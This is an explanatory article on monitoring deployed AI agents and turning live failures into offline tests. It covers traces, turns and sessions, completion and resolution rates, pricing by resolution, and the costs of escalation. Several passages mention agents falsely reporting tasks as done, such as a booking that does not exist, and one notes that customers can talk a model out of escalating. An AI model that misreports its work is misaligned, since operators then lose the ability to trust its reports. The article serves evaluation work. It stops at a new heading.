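# Monitoring deployed AI agents and feeding the results back into offline tests

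## What is measured: agents, runs and test sets

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as running code or changing records, to carry out a task over several steps. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, process insurance claims and investigate outages, and they need to know how often the agents get the work right. Before a release, a team can run the agent on a fixed set of tasks with known correct results. After the release, the team can monitor the agent on real tasks, but the correct result is often unknown. Teams can turn failures in live use into stored tests, then use those tests to help decide whether to release the next version.

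Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of live use by the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent in nearly the same way, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. A model alone only produces output. The software around it, which developers call a harness or scaffold, passes the model's requests to the tools and feeds the results back. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together. Changing the model, an instruction or a tool therefore creates a new version of the agent and can break something that worked.

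A run is an agent's whole attempt at a task, from the request to the point where the agent finishes, hands over or has to stop. Suppose a customer asks an online shop's refund agent for the money back on a kettle. The agent looks up the order, checks that the kettle has arrived at the warehouse, and asks whether the customer wants store credit or a card refund. The customer picks the card, and the run ends when the agent has issued the refund and confirmed it.

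### What a trace contains

A trace is the stored record of a run, with its messages, tool calls, tool results, times and costs. Traces vary in how much of this they hold. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for software logs, has a draft format for agents called *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. It has fields for the agent's version, the conversation, the model, the type of any error and the number of tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill), including those served from the provider's cache. The text of the messages is recorded only if the operator turns that option on. A shop that leaves it off can still count steps and add up costs, but nobody can later read what the customer asked for. Automatic scoring also needs the text. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* lists inputs, outputs, instructions and tool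 definitions among the things an agent must export before the service can score it.

Coding agents keep detailed logs by default. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the logs of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which contain timestamped user messages, visible output, tool calls and tool results, plus the token use of each model call. The logs also include the model's reasoning, but it is encrypted, so even a full trace shows what the agent did and what results it got, but only partly why it acted that way.

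The agent's last message can also be wrong about what happened. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the refund agent, the payment ledger records the outcome.

### Steps, turns, runs and sessions

The kettle refund took five steps, counting each call to the model and any tool calls it produces as one step. The agent looked up the order, checked the return, asked the question, issued the refund and confirmed it. This took two turns, where a turn is the work an agent does between two messages from a person. The whole refund was one run. If the customer stays in the same chat window and asks about a late parcel, a second run begins in the same user session.

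These words have no fixed meaning across the industry. Anthropic's documentation for agent developers counts each cycle of model response and tool execution as one turn, so the kettle refund takes at least three. The company's study of live use instead counts one turn from when the agent starts working until it stops. In AWS's *Agent details*, which documents a monitoring service from Amazon's cloud business, a trace covers one agent execution or request, and a session can contain several traces. A team that copies a "per turn" or "per trace" figure from elsewhere has to check how the source defined the term.

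The choice of unit can change a figure substantially. Zhu and colleagues collected 4,265 coding sessions from 43 developers, including themselves, between September 2025 and June 2026, and priced them at the providers' list rates. Their "request" runs from one user message to the agent's final response, which is close to a turn as defined above.

| Unit | Mean cost | Median cost | Mean duration |
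|---|---|---|---|
| Session | $9.70 | $0.61 | 8.2 hours |
| Request | $1.01 | $0.33 | 4.3 minutes |
| Step | $0.11 | $0.07 | about 28 seconds |

All three rows describe the same work. Most of the 8.2 hours is spent waiting for a person's next message, and these gaps make up 92.3% of session time. A few very large sessions pull the mean above the median. The median session contains one request, while the mean is 9.2. The public data set has grown since then, and SyFI's *TraceLab*, the project's live page, now gives a mean of 10.1 requests per session, with the median still at one.

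Rates of human intervention also depend on who is measured and in what unit. In Anthropic's data, new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. In the same study, interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. These results do not conflict, because they cover different people and one is measured per turn, the other per session.

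The interruption rate depends on the unit used to count it. Suppose people interrupt 50 times in 100 sessions, each with ten turns of eight steps. That is about 0.6% of steps and 5% of turns. The share of sessions with an interruption depends on how the interruptions are distributed. If they fall on turns at random, about 40% of sessions contain at least one. If five users each interrupt every turn of one session and nobody else interrupts, the share is 5%.

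The unit of measurement also affects how much weight each agent's work has in a sample. Anthropic cannot reliably link its outside customers' separate requests into sessions, so for those customers it sampled individual tool calls, and software engineering accounted for nearly half. In such a sample, a coding agent that edits files 200 times has 200 chances of being included, while the refund agent has three. Software engineering could therefore make up a much smaller share of agents or tasks than of tool calls.

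The run is the sensible unit for the shop, because the shop wants to know whether each request ended in the right refund.

### Offline evaluation and online monitoring

Offline evaluation means testing a version of an agent on a fixed set of tasks, away from real users. Each task has a starting situation and a success criterion, which a grader (code, a model or a person) applies to decide whether a run succeeded. Because a model's output varies between attempts, testers usually run each task several times. Online monitoring means measuring the agent while it works on real tasks for real users. Google Cloud's service is broadly typical. About every ten minutes, it samples recent traces, scores them and adds the scores to a chart. This is meant to catch quality drift, a decline over time caused by changes in user behaviour or outside data, even when nobody has changed the agent.

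The main difference between offline tests and live monitoring is whether the correct answer is known in advance. In an offline test, the shop invents or copies an order, works out the correct refund, and compares the agent's refund with it. It can repeat the test after every change to the agent without risking anyone's money, but the result means little if the stored orders look nothing like real ones. Live traffic consists of real orders, but the shop has no correct refunds to compare against, and as Anthropic notes, problems reach users before the team knows about them.

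### Once round the loop

Suppose a customer buys a kettle and a toaster for $75 and returns only the toaster, which cost $30, but the agent refunds the full $75. This live run leaves a trace. A grader compares the refund with the warehouse's list of returned goods and marks the run as a wrong closure, meaning that the agent closed the task as finished although the result was wrong. (How a grader can know this for a live task is a separate problem.) An engineer then diagnoses the error by reading the trace and finds that the order tool outputs only the order's total, so the agent never had a price for the toaster.

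The engineer stores the case as a new test with the same message, a copy of the same order, and $30 as the expected refund. The team changes the tool so that it returns a price for each item. Before the changed agent reaches customers, it has to pass a release gate. In this shop, that means passing the new test and the older regression tests, which check whether earlier behavior and fixes still work. Then the new version goes live, and its runs produce new traces.

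Diagnosis was easy here because the tool's reply was in the trace, but the feedback loop often fails at this step. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 about products built on language models, including agents. Some teams had plenty of evaluation results but could not use them to make improvements, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the document search or the model itself. Few traces become tests, even when much of the process is automated. *Trace2Eval* (2026) started with 20,000 live traces of coding agents, of which 14,603 concerned code, and ended with 129 test tasks.

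### Two versions of the refund agent

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 refund requests a week. Each request is one task, and the agent makes one run per task. It either closes the request itself or escalates it to a person. The team has two versions of the agent. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Requests per week | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
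| Escalated to a person | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Escalated, agent would have got it wrong | 1,000 | 600 |
| Escalated, agent would have got it right | 1,000 | 400 |
| Closed by the agent | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Closed, result wrong | 600 | 1,400 |
| Closed, result right | 7,400 | 7,600 |

Version B closes 90% of requests without a person, compared with 80% for A. This share is called the containment rate, and judged by this rate alone, B is the better agent. B also closes 200 more requests correctly than A, but it closes 800 more wrongly. If neither version could escalate requests to a person, B would get 2,000 wrong and A would get 1,600 wrong. A's error rate also depends on the denominator, because its 600 wrong closures are 6% of all requests but 7.5% of the requests it closed.

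A real team could count only some of the numbers in this table. It would know the requests, escalations and closures, because software counts those as they happen. It would miss most of the wrong closures, because a customer who got $45 too much has little reason to write back. The "would have" rows are even harder to fill in, because a person took over those requests and the team can only infer what the agent would have done. The team has to estimate the missing numbers by grading samples of closed runs, by giving a new version the beginnings of old requests, or by assigning customers to the two versions at random and comparing the results.

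### How deployed teams evaluated in 2025

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied what teams with working agents did between April and November 2025. They interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and six in pilot use. Their online survey, which ran from July 28 to October 29, received 306 valid responses, and they kept the 86 about systems in production or pilot use.

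Fifteen of the 20 interviewed cases (75%) had no benchmark set, which the researchers define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live system. Of the other five, one wrote its set from scratch with expert labels, and four built theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets, which is roughly the step from trace to test described above. The interviews suggest that many teams were held back more by the difficulty of building a set than by lack of interest. Regulated fields had little public data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. One company adapted its agent so heavily to each client that no single test set fitted them all. The team behind an insurance agent could tell whether a decision was right only much later, from a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient.

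In the survey, 74% of respondents relied on human checking, 52% used model graders (a language model that scores the agent's output) and 42% used fixed rules. These percentages are based on 31 respondents rather than 86, because the question was in an optional part of the questionnaire. Respondents could select several methods, and 39% combined model graders with human checking. According to the paper's abstract, 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents were not asked which method they relied on most. They were asked which methods "currently integrated into your system" gave them confidence in the output, so the results don't distinguish experts who approve each live answer from those who label test cases.

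Even if the 31 answers had come from a random sample, the true share using human checking could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The sample was not random. The researchers found interviewees through professional networks and agent events, and could interview only people whose companies allowed it. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The researchers distributed the survey through Berkeley's own agent course and summit, an industry meetup and social media. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of prevalence. The systems are also dated. The models that interviewees named were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Of the 60 respondents who answered on this point, 68% had agents that took ten steps or fewer before a person had to act, and human checking is a good deal easier to sustain with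 such short runs.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* survey found that 52.4% of organisations ran offline evaluations on test sets and 37.3% ran online evaluations. Among respondents with agents in production, 94% had some way to observe what the agents did. LangChain sells tools for tracing and evaluating agents, and its respondents may care more about evaluation than most organisations do. "Offline evaluations on test sets" is also a broader category than curated sets with expected outputs, so it is not surprising that the offline figure is higher than the interview study's five in 20.

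## Deciding whether a live task was completed

A completion rate is the number of successful tasks divided by the number of tasks that came in. Software can count the tasks that came in, but somebody has to decide which ones succeeded. To judge a live request, the shop would have to do the task again by reading the message, checking what reached the warehouse and applying the refund policy. Doing that for all 10,000 requests a week would remove most of the benefit of using the agent. Some requests have no right answer yet, as when a customer reports a missing parcel and the courier is still looking for it. On others, two competent employees could disagree, for example about whether a scratched kettle is faulty.

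### Evidence that stands in for a right answer

Teams therefore rely on substitutes, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Refund agent | Coding agent | Usual delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resulting state | The ledger shows a refund | The tests pass | Seconds to hours | The action happened, but it was the wrong action |
| Later outcome | The customer does not write again | The change stays in the code | Days to months | Errors that nobody notices look like successes |
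| Explicit rating | The customer confirms that it helped | The developer rates the result | Minutes to days | Few people answer, and a pleasing error scores well |
| Behaviour | The customer leaves | The developer asks for another try | Minutes to hours | Giving up looks like being satisfied |
| Agent's own report | "Your refund is on its way" | "The bug is fixed" | None | The agent is wrong about its own work |

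One way to decide whether a task was completed is to check the system that the agent was supposed to change, not just the conversation. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), a discussion among users of Intercom's customer service agent Fin, one participant pointed out that a customer can leave happy after reading that a refund is on its way, whether or not the payment went through. The suggested remedy was to look up each of these conversations in the payment system and flag the ones where the record had not changed. This would catch a missing refund but not the $75 refund for a $30 toaster, because the ledger does show a refund. To catch that, the shop also has to compare the amount with the price of the returned items. Software tests have a similar limit, since they cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test.

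Later outcomes can reveal errors that no rule anticipated, but customers mostly report the errors that hurt them, so the shop learns of underpayments more often than overpayments. A customer who comes back may also have a new problem, which would make the contact a false alarm. The shop may miss other cases because a customer who gives up on the chat may phone or email instead. Another participant in evidueMaker's discussion described how to find these cases. The team matches records by customer instead of by conversation, flags any contact on another channel within 72 hours, and repeats the count at seven days to see how much it changes. Someone then reads a sample of the flagged contacts to separate old problems from new ones.

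Ratings come from the person who knows best what they wanted, but a satisfied customer may still have received the wrong refund. Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*, reports that 80% of customer sessions at the online bank Lunar end without human involvement, and that 70% of those get the top rating by the bank's own measurements. Lunar's technology chief says this is higher than when people answered everything. The 80% is a containment rate, which doesn't show whether the tasks were completed. The ratings are stronger evidence of completion if more of the customers gave one, and the comparison with human staff is fair only if staff and the agent had equally hard questions.

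Behaviour data covers every user, including people who never rate anything, but it is hard to interpret. A developer who asks for another try may be correcting a failure or refining something that mostly worked. Even continued use of a product is ambiguous. Goel and Hegde (2026), in *The eval signal that predicts 3x agent retention*, compared automatic scores of agent sessions at Amplitude, which sells software for this kind of analysis, with whether people kept using the agent. Established users came back at rates within about 5% of the average, whether their sessions were good or bad. First-time users who had a good first session used the agent much more in later weeks. These are correlations, but they suggest that established users put up with failures because the agent is already part of their work. If so, their return is poor evidence that the last task succeeded.

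The agent's own report that it completed a task is available immediately and takes no extra work to collect. But it can be plainly wrong, as when an agent says it booked a flight and no reservation exists, so it is most useful as a claim to check against the system's records.

### Four completion rates for the same week

Version A of the refund agent has a different completion rate under each definition. The numbers are invented, and all four rates are calculated over all 10,000 requests.

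| Definition of "completed" | Requests | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a person | 8,000 | 80% |
| Closed, and the customer did not return within a week | 7,660 | 76.6% |
| Closed, and the result was right | 7,400 | 74% |
| Confirmed by the customer | 3,200 | 32% |

The shop can compute every row except the third, which is the one it wants. The no-return rate of 76.6% is close to that row's 74%, but partly by luck. Suppose that of the 340 customers who came back, 240 had received a wrong refund and 100 had received the right one but wanted to know when it would arrive. The shop then leaves 100 right closures out of its count and includes 360 wrong ones, which gives 7,400 − 100 + 360 = 7,660. It has misjudged 460 requests, but the errors partly offset each other. If the agent began to overpay more customers and underpay fewer, not as many would come back, and the no-return rate could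 rise while the refunds got no better.

The 32% is low mainly because most customers don't reply. The shop could raise it by asking "Did this solve your problem?" more prominently, without changing any refunds. Some of the 3,200 confirmed closures may also be wrong, because a customer who was refunded too much may be glad to confirm.

The denominator matters here, as it did for the error rate. Of the requests that version A closed, 92.5% were closed correctly, but the shop could raise that figure by letting the agent attempt only the easiest requests.

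### What counts as resolved in customer service

Companies that sell customer service agents usually call a completed task a resolution, and some charge for each one. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its agent, Fin, and recognises two kinds. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks" after Fin's last answer. In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, Intercom cancels the charge. It also does not charge when Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer ignored.

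Intercom also counts and charges for an assumed resolution when a frustrated customer reads the answer and leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates. The resolution still counts if a human support agent joins the conversation, as long as Fin has already answered and the customer has not asked for further help. Intercom can therefore count a conversation as resolved even if the problem was not solved or a person took part.

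The company defines a resolution more strictly in its marketing than in its billing. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* reports an average resolution rate of 76% and says that only "genuine, positive resolutions" count. It criticises containment rates because they include customers who get a vague answer and leave, an outcome very close to an assumed resolution.

Suppose the refund shop paid for version A on Intercom's terms, with one request per conversation. If all 340 returning customers replied in their old conversations, the shop would pay for 7,660 resolutions, or about $7,583 a week. If they all phoned instead, it would pay for 8,000, or $7,920. A contract that covered only confirmed resolutions would cost $3,168. The refunds are identical in all three cases. Revenue under this pricing depends on the count of resolutions, which is only an estimate of performance, although Intercom has said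 that "our revenue was directly tied to Fin's performance".

Little is known about how often the count is wrong. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025), an Intercom customer, reviewed four weeks of tickets. Fin had taken part in 40, and Intercom had marked 16 of them as resolved, but bosbeest judged that Fin had not solved 9 of those 16. By that judgment, Fin resolved 7 of the 40 tickets, or 17.5%, rather than the official 40% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently by mistake). But in evidueMaker's discussion, a user with about 2,000 conversations a month had audited Fin several times and typically found only a handful that were wrongly marked. Both are informal reports from single companies, and the error rate probably depends a good deal on the questions customers ask.

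Zendesk, a competitor, has separated the two kinds of evidence in its pricing since May 18, 2026. It waits 72 hours for the customer to follow up, and then a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent solved the problem. A conversation that passes is a "verified resolution" and counts against the business's paid allowance, while one that fails is a "contained resolution" and does not. This removes some of the reward for silence, but the model judges only the text, and a confident message about a refund reads the same whether or not the refund was paid. Human reviewers have the same problem when they read only the conversation, as they did when Ada, another seller of such agents, compared its automatic ratings with human ones. Ada said in an OpenAI customer story that the two agreed 80–90% of the time.

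Whether silent visitors count as resolved can change a published resolution rate more than any plausible difference between products. In *The AI resolution rate gap*, Jovanović tallied 29,003 conversations from Outlearn, a smaller seller that competes with Intercom and Zendesk. The agent closed 45.9% without a person, though not necessarily with a correct answer, and handed over 5.7%. In the other 48.4%, the visitor left or stopped replying. Counting all of those as resolved would raise the rate to 94.3%, which is an upper limit because some silent visitors surely left without an answer. Outlearn has an interest in making its rivals' figures look inflated, but the arithmetic holds regardless. Jovanović also read the public pages of twelve sellers on September 5, 2026, and found that ten published a resolution rate but only three of those defined a resolution.

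An early and much-repeated figure came from Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which said in February 2024 that its assistant, built with OpenAI, handled two-thirds of customer service chats and did the work of 700 full-time employees (Fortune, 2024). Klarna also reported that repeat inquiries fell by 25% and that conversations took two minutes instead of 11. The two-thirds figure measures how many chats the assistant handled, not how many problems it solved. Conversations could be shorter because the assistant solved problems quickly or because customers gave up quickly. The drop in repeat inquiries is better evidence, but TechRadar suggested that part of it could come from people who did not want to deal with a chatbot.

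Later accounts of Klarna are more cautious. *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026), a Polish trade article from August, reports that Klarna found it still needed experts for complicated cases. This is compatible with the original two-thirds figure, because an assistant can take most of the chats and still fail on the hard ones. The article's headline says Klarna laid off 700 people, but the 700 in the 2024 announcement was an estimate of equivalent work, and TechRadar's headline distinguished it from a layoff of 700 employees in 2022.

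### Pull requests, merges, reverts and releases

Software work leaves a longer record. A developer or an agent proposes a change in a pull request. If the reviewers accept it, they merge it into the main code. If the change causes trouble, someone may revert it, or undo it with another change. The team later packages many merged changes into a release for users.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but AI may not explain the whole rise. The researchers compared developers before and after they adopted the tools, relative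 to colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

The share of pull requests that merged fell only a little, from 91% to 85%, which suggests that most of the extra work was good enough to accept. But a merge in 2026 was weaker evidence of good work than one in early 2025, because fewer people had looked closely at the code. People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the target and 68% at the end. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

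For this reason, He and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the merge. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times while pull requests rose 1.8 times, so the share of reverts did not go up. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but it does not cover undiscovered defects, outages, or code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, an article from the coding-tool company Cursor, Schulz summarises a University of Chicago study with a similar pattern. Companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor's agent became the default, and the revert rate did not change significantly.

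Merge rates also have a denominator problem, because they leave out conversations that never led to a pull request. In June 2026 data from Cursor, 67% of the pull requests from one-turn conversations with its cloud agents merged, compared with 59% of those from conversations of twelve or more turns. But only about a third of the short conversations led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five of the long ones. The long conversations were thus about twice as likely to end in a merge.

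Releases are further from the individual task. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. It added up the effects of three kinds of tool: code autocompletion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level before AI tools |
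|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The release figure covers only developers who had made releases before, and it excludes agents that work alone, because they could not publish a release themselves. The gap between the two figures does not measure how often agents failed, because one release can contain hundreds of commits and has to wait for people to review the code and decide what to ship. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers.

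The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The researchers could not tell whether the added apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

A merged change that is still in place some weeks later is probably the most practical of these measures for judging a single coding task. Commits mostly record activity, and a release depends on too many other changes and decisions.

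### What happens when the measure earns a reward

He et al. cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Developers at their company do not seem to have gamed the target. The obvious way would have been to split work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. A merge still became weaker evidence that a task was completed, because each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle and most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment.

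Suppose the refund shop pays its support manager a bonus for containment. The manager can make the button for reaching a person harder to find. The engineers can instruct the agent to escalate only as a last resort, and they might end up with something like version B. Most of B's additional closures are wrong, but they earn the same bonus as correct ones. This can also happen without anyone intending it. If the team tries many instructions and keeps whichever gives the highest containment, it will tend to keep those that discourage customers from asking again. If it selects by customer ratings instead, it will tend to keep those that make the agent refund too generously.

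Pairing containment with a later outcome limits this, because customers who did not get what they needed often come back. In the example above, 40% of the customers with wrong refunds returned to version A, as did about 1.4% of those with right ones. If the same shares applied to version B, about 663 of its customers would return. The share of closed requests that lead to a return would then rise from 4.3% with A to 7.4% with B, which is a clear warning. The warning is less clear if the shop merges the two measures into one rate. The share of requests closed with no return would be 76.6% for A and 83.4% for B, so B would still appear to lead by almost seven points, although its real lead in right closures is two points.

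Returns also miss the overpaid customers in both versions. To find them, the shop needs evidence that does not depend on a complaint, such as a sample of refunds checked against the warehouse's list, though the graders will also make errors. In software, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output.

A paired measure also takes longer. A customer whose request the agent closed on Sunday has had little time to return by Monday, so the newest figures look too good. The shop can avoid this by waiting to report each week's no-return rate until every customer from that week has had the full seven days to return.

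## Escalation: when the agent hands a task to a person

An escalation happens when the agent, or a rule built around it, hands a task or a decision to a person. Version A of the refund agent escalates 2,000 of the shop's 10,000 weekly requests, and version B escalates 1,000. Each escalation takes staff time, which is mostly wasted if the agent would have got the refund right. The shop therefore needs to know which requests the agent escalates as well as how many.

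### What starts an escalation

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule, such as sending every refund above $500 to an employee. *How to Build an AI Support Agent* (Tech With RJ, 2026) describes a hackathon project in which an ordinary Python function decides whether to escalate before a language model drafts any reply. It gives three reasons for keeping this decision away from the model: a customer can persuade the model not to escalate, a model update can change where the same request goes, and a model that has to both decide and answer tends to answer. A fixed rule avoids these problems but covers only the risks that someone anticipated.

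An agent can also escalate when its confidence is low. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a live system that acts only when its confidence is above a set level. Otherwise, a human operator takes over, and the system later resumes where the operator left off. In an A/B test with about 15,000 customers per group, the system cut operators' active time by 39% without lowering the quality of support.

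Tool failures are easier to detect than low confidence. If the warehouse system does not respond, the refund agent cannot check the return and should hand the task to a person. The agent in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) escalates when it cannot retrieve the data it needs, when a request falls outside its defined routines, or when it has low confidence in its reply.

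Customers can ask for a person too. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), a customer service agent keeps a running record of its clarifying questions and of requests for a person. A fixed policy determines whether to hand over the task based on this record rather than on a single keyword.

The last trigger is the agent's own judgement. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds to failures in the systems that test and release the company's code. Under one sample rule, the agent pages the on-call engineer if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known deployment, but it can also escalate based on its own reading of the evidence.

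The trace should record which trigger caused each escalation. If escalations double because the warehouse system keeps failing, the team has to repair a tool, and changing the agent's instructions won't help.

### What a good handover contains

An employee who receives only "customer wants a refund" has to start again. A useful handover from the refund agent contains the request, the order, what the agent checked and found, the refund it would have made, and the question the employee has to settle. It also lists any action the agent has already taken, so nobody refunds the customer twice.

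The team that runs the servers for Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, built an incident agent around this kind of handover. The team's software starts one agent session for each ticket. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's responses were stalling midway. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent had posted a diagnosis that narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity problem. It also reported that customers were affected, ruled out other explanations, recommended a next step and linked each claim to the query behind it. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and gave a one-sentence decision on what to do.

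In this design, the agent investigates and a person makes the decision. The agent's tool calls are 96.9% read-only, so most of its mistakes can mislead an engineer but cannot break anything directly. When a question is ambiguous, the system sends it to models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. A shared tracker also stops ten agents that detect the same incident from each filing a ticket with another team.

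Anthropic reports a similar speed for its on-call agent, which posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Both accounts come from the teams that built the agents. A fast diagnosis can still be wrong, and measuring accuracy requires comparing each diagnosis with the cause engineers eventually confirm.

### When an escalation is worth its cost

Suppose that a wrong refund costs the shop $25 on average and that an employee costs $6 per request (both figures are invented). Let *p* be the chance that the agent would get a particular request wrong. If the agent closes the request, the expected cost is *p* × $25. If it escalates, the cost is $6. The shop should therefore escalate when

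*p* × $25 > $6, or *p* > 6/25 = 24%.

Letting the agent close the request costs $2.50 on average when its chance of error is 10%, which is less than paying an employee to handle it. The average cost rises to $10 when the chance of error is 40%, and the employee is then cheaper.

The rule goes back to Chow (1970), who worked out when a classifier should reject an input instead of labelling it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, uses three costs, which rise from a correct prediction to a rejection to an error. If correct predictions cost nothing, the classifier should reject an input when its probability of error is above the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same threshold for AI agents but express it as confidence in being right. For the shop, the threshold is 1 − 6/25, or 76%, so the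 agent should escalate whenever its confidence is lower.

The threshold depends heavily on what is at stake. If a wrong answer about a stolen bank card would cost $2,000, the threshold drops to 0.3%. Hardly any agent can reach that level of certainty, so a fixed rule that always escalates such requests gives almost the same result and is much easier to check.

The formula also relies on three assumptions that often fail. First, the agent's confidence has to be calibrated, meaning that when it gives requests a 30% chance of error, about 30% of them go wrong. Chow assumed the true probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems they usually are not, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule did badly when the estimates were far off. If the refund agent underestimates its chance of error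 by 15 percentage points, it will escalate only when the true chance is above 39%, and it will close many requests that an employee should have seen.

Second, the person has to handle the request correctly. If employees make the wrong refund on 5% of escalated requests, an escalation costs $6 plus 5% of $25, or $7.25, and the threshold rises to 29%. Third, somebody has to be free to take the request, because the $6 covers only the time spent on it, not the harm from a long wait.

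The agent also has to tell risky requests from safe ones. Version A would get 16% of all requests wrong, which is below the escalation threshold, so if it assigned every request a 16% chance of error, it would never escalate.

### Precision and recall

An escalation counts as needed if the agent would have got the request wrong. Each request then falls into one of four groups.

| | Needed (agent wrong) | Not needed (agent right) |
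|---|---|---|
| Version A, escalated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Version A, closed | 600 | 7,400 |
| Version B, escalated | 600 | 400 |
| Version B, closed | 1,400 | 7,600 |

Precision is the share of escalations that were needed. Recall is the share of needed escalations that the agent made.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1,000 / 2,000 = 50% | 1,000 / 1,600 = 62.5% |
| Version B | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 600 / 2,000 = 30% |

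B escalates half as often as A, although it needs at least as much help. It fails to escalate 1,400 of the 2,000 requests that it should. B makes 600 fewer needless escalations, which is a real improvement. The rest of the drop comes from 400 requests that B should have passed to an employee, as A would have.

The shop shouldn't aim for 100% precision, and 50% isn't necessarily poor. With a threshold of 24%, a request with a 30% chance of error is worth escalating even though the agent would get it right seven times in ten. A needless escalation wastes $6, while a missed one costs $19 more than escalating would have. At these costs, B's gain in precision doesn't make up for its loss of recall.

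Requests from customers who just want to talk to a person don't fit this table well. The agent might have got the refund right, so the escalation counts as needless, but the shop may still want to honour the request. It makes sense to count these requests separately.

The escalation rate combines three quantities:

escalation rate = error rate × recall / precision

Here the error rate is the share of all requests that the agent would get wrong without a person. The escalation rate is therefore 16% × 62.5% / 50% = 20% for A and 20% × 30% / 60% = 10% for B. If the escalation rate falls next month, a team that sees only that rate cannot tell why. The agent may be making fewer errors, catching fewer of them or escalating less often without need. The requests may also have become easier, as they might after a holiday season full of damaged parcels, or someone may have raised the $500 limit.

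### Finding the escalations that never happened

Needless escalations are easy to notice because an employee opens each one and finds an ordinary refund. If the agent stored the refund it would have made, software can compare it with the employee's decision and directly compute the precision of the agent's escalations. A missed escalation looks like any other closed request, so nobody has a reason to open it.

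Feedback from users finds only a few of these cases. Mendral's *how we know if our agent is right* reports 60 days of user feedback on one company's agent, which investigates software incidents. Users dismissed 81 incidents as not real problems and asked for a reassessment in 94 sessions. The company considers these its cleanest signals, but together they cover less than 2% of investigations. Users gave a thumbs up or down in only 0.14% of completed sessions.

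The shop can estimate its missed escalations by auditing a random sample of closed requests. Suppose employees redo 400 of version A's 8,000 closures, working out each refund before they look at the agent's answer, and find 30 wrong. That is 7.5%, or an estimated 600 wrong closures in the week, give or take roughly 200. Version A also made 1,000 needed escalations, so its estimated recall is 1,000 / 1,600, or 62.5%. The same audit of version B would find about 62 wrong refunds.

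The sample has to be random, because complaints come mostly from underpaid customers. At ten minutes per request, the audit takes about 67 hours, so the shop may prefer to spread it over several weeks.

### Experiments on when agents ask for help

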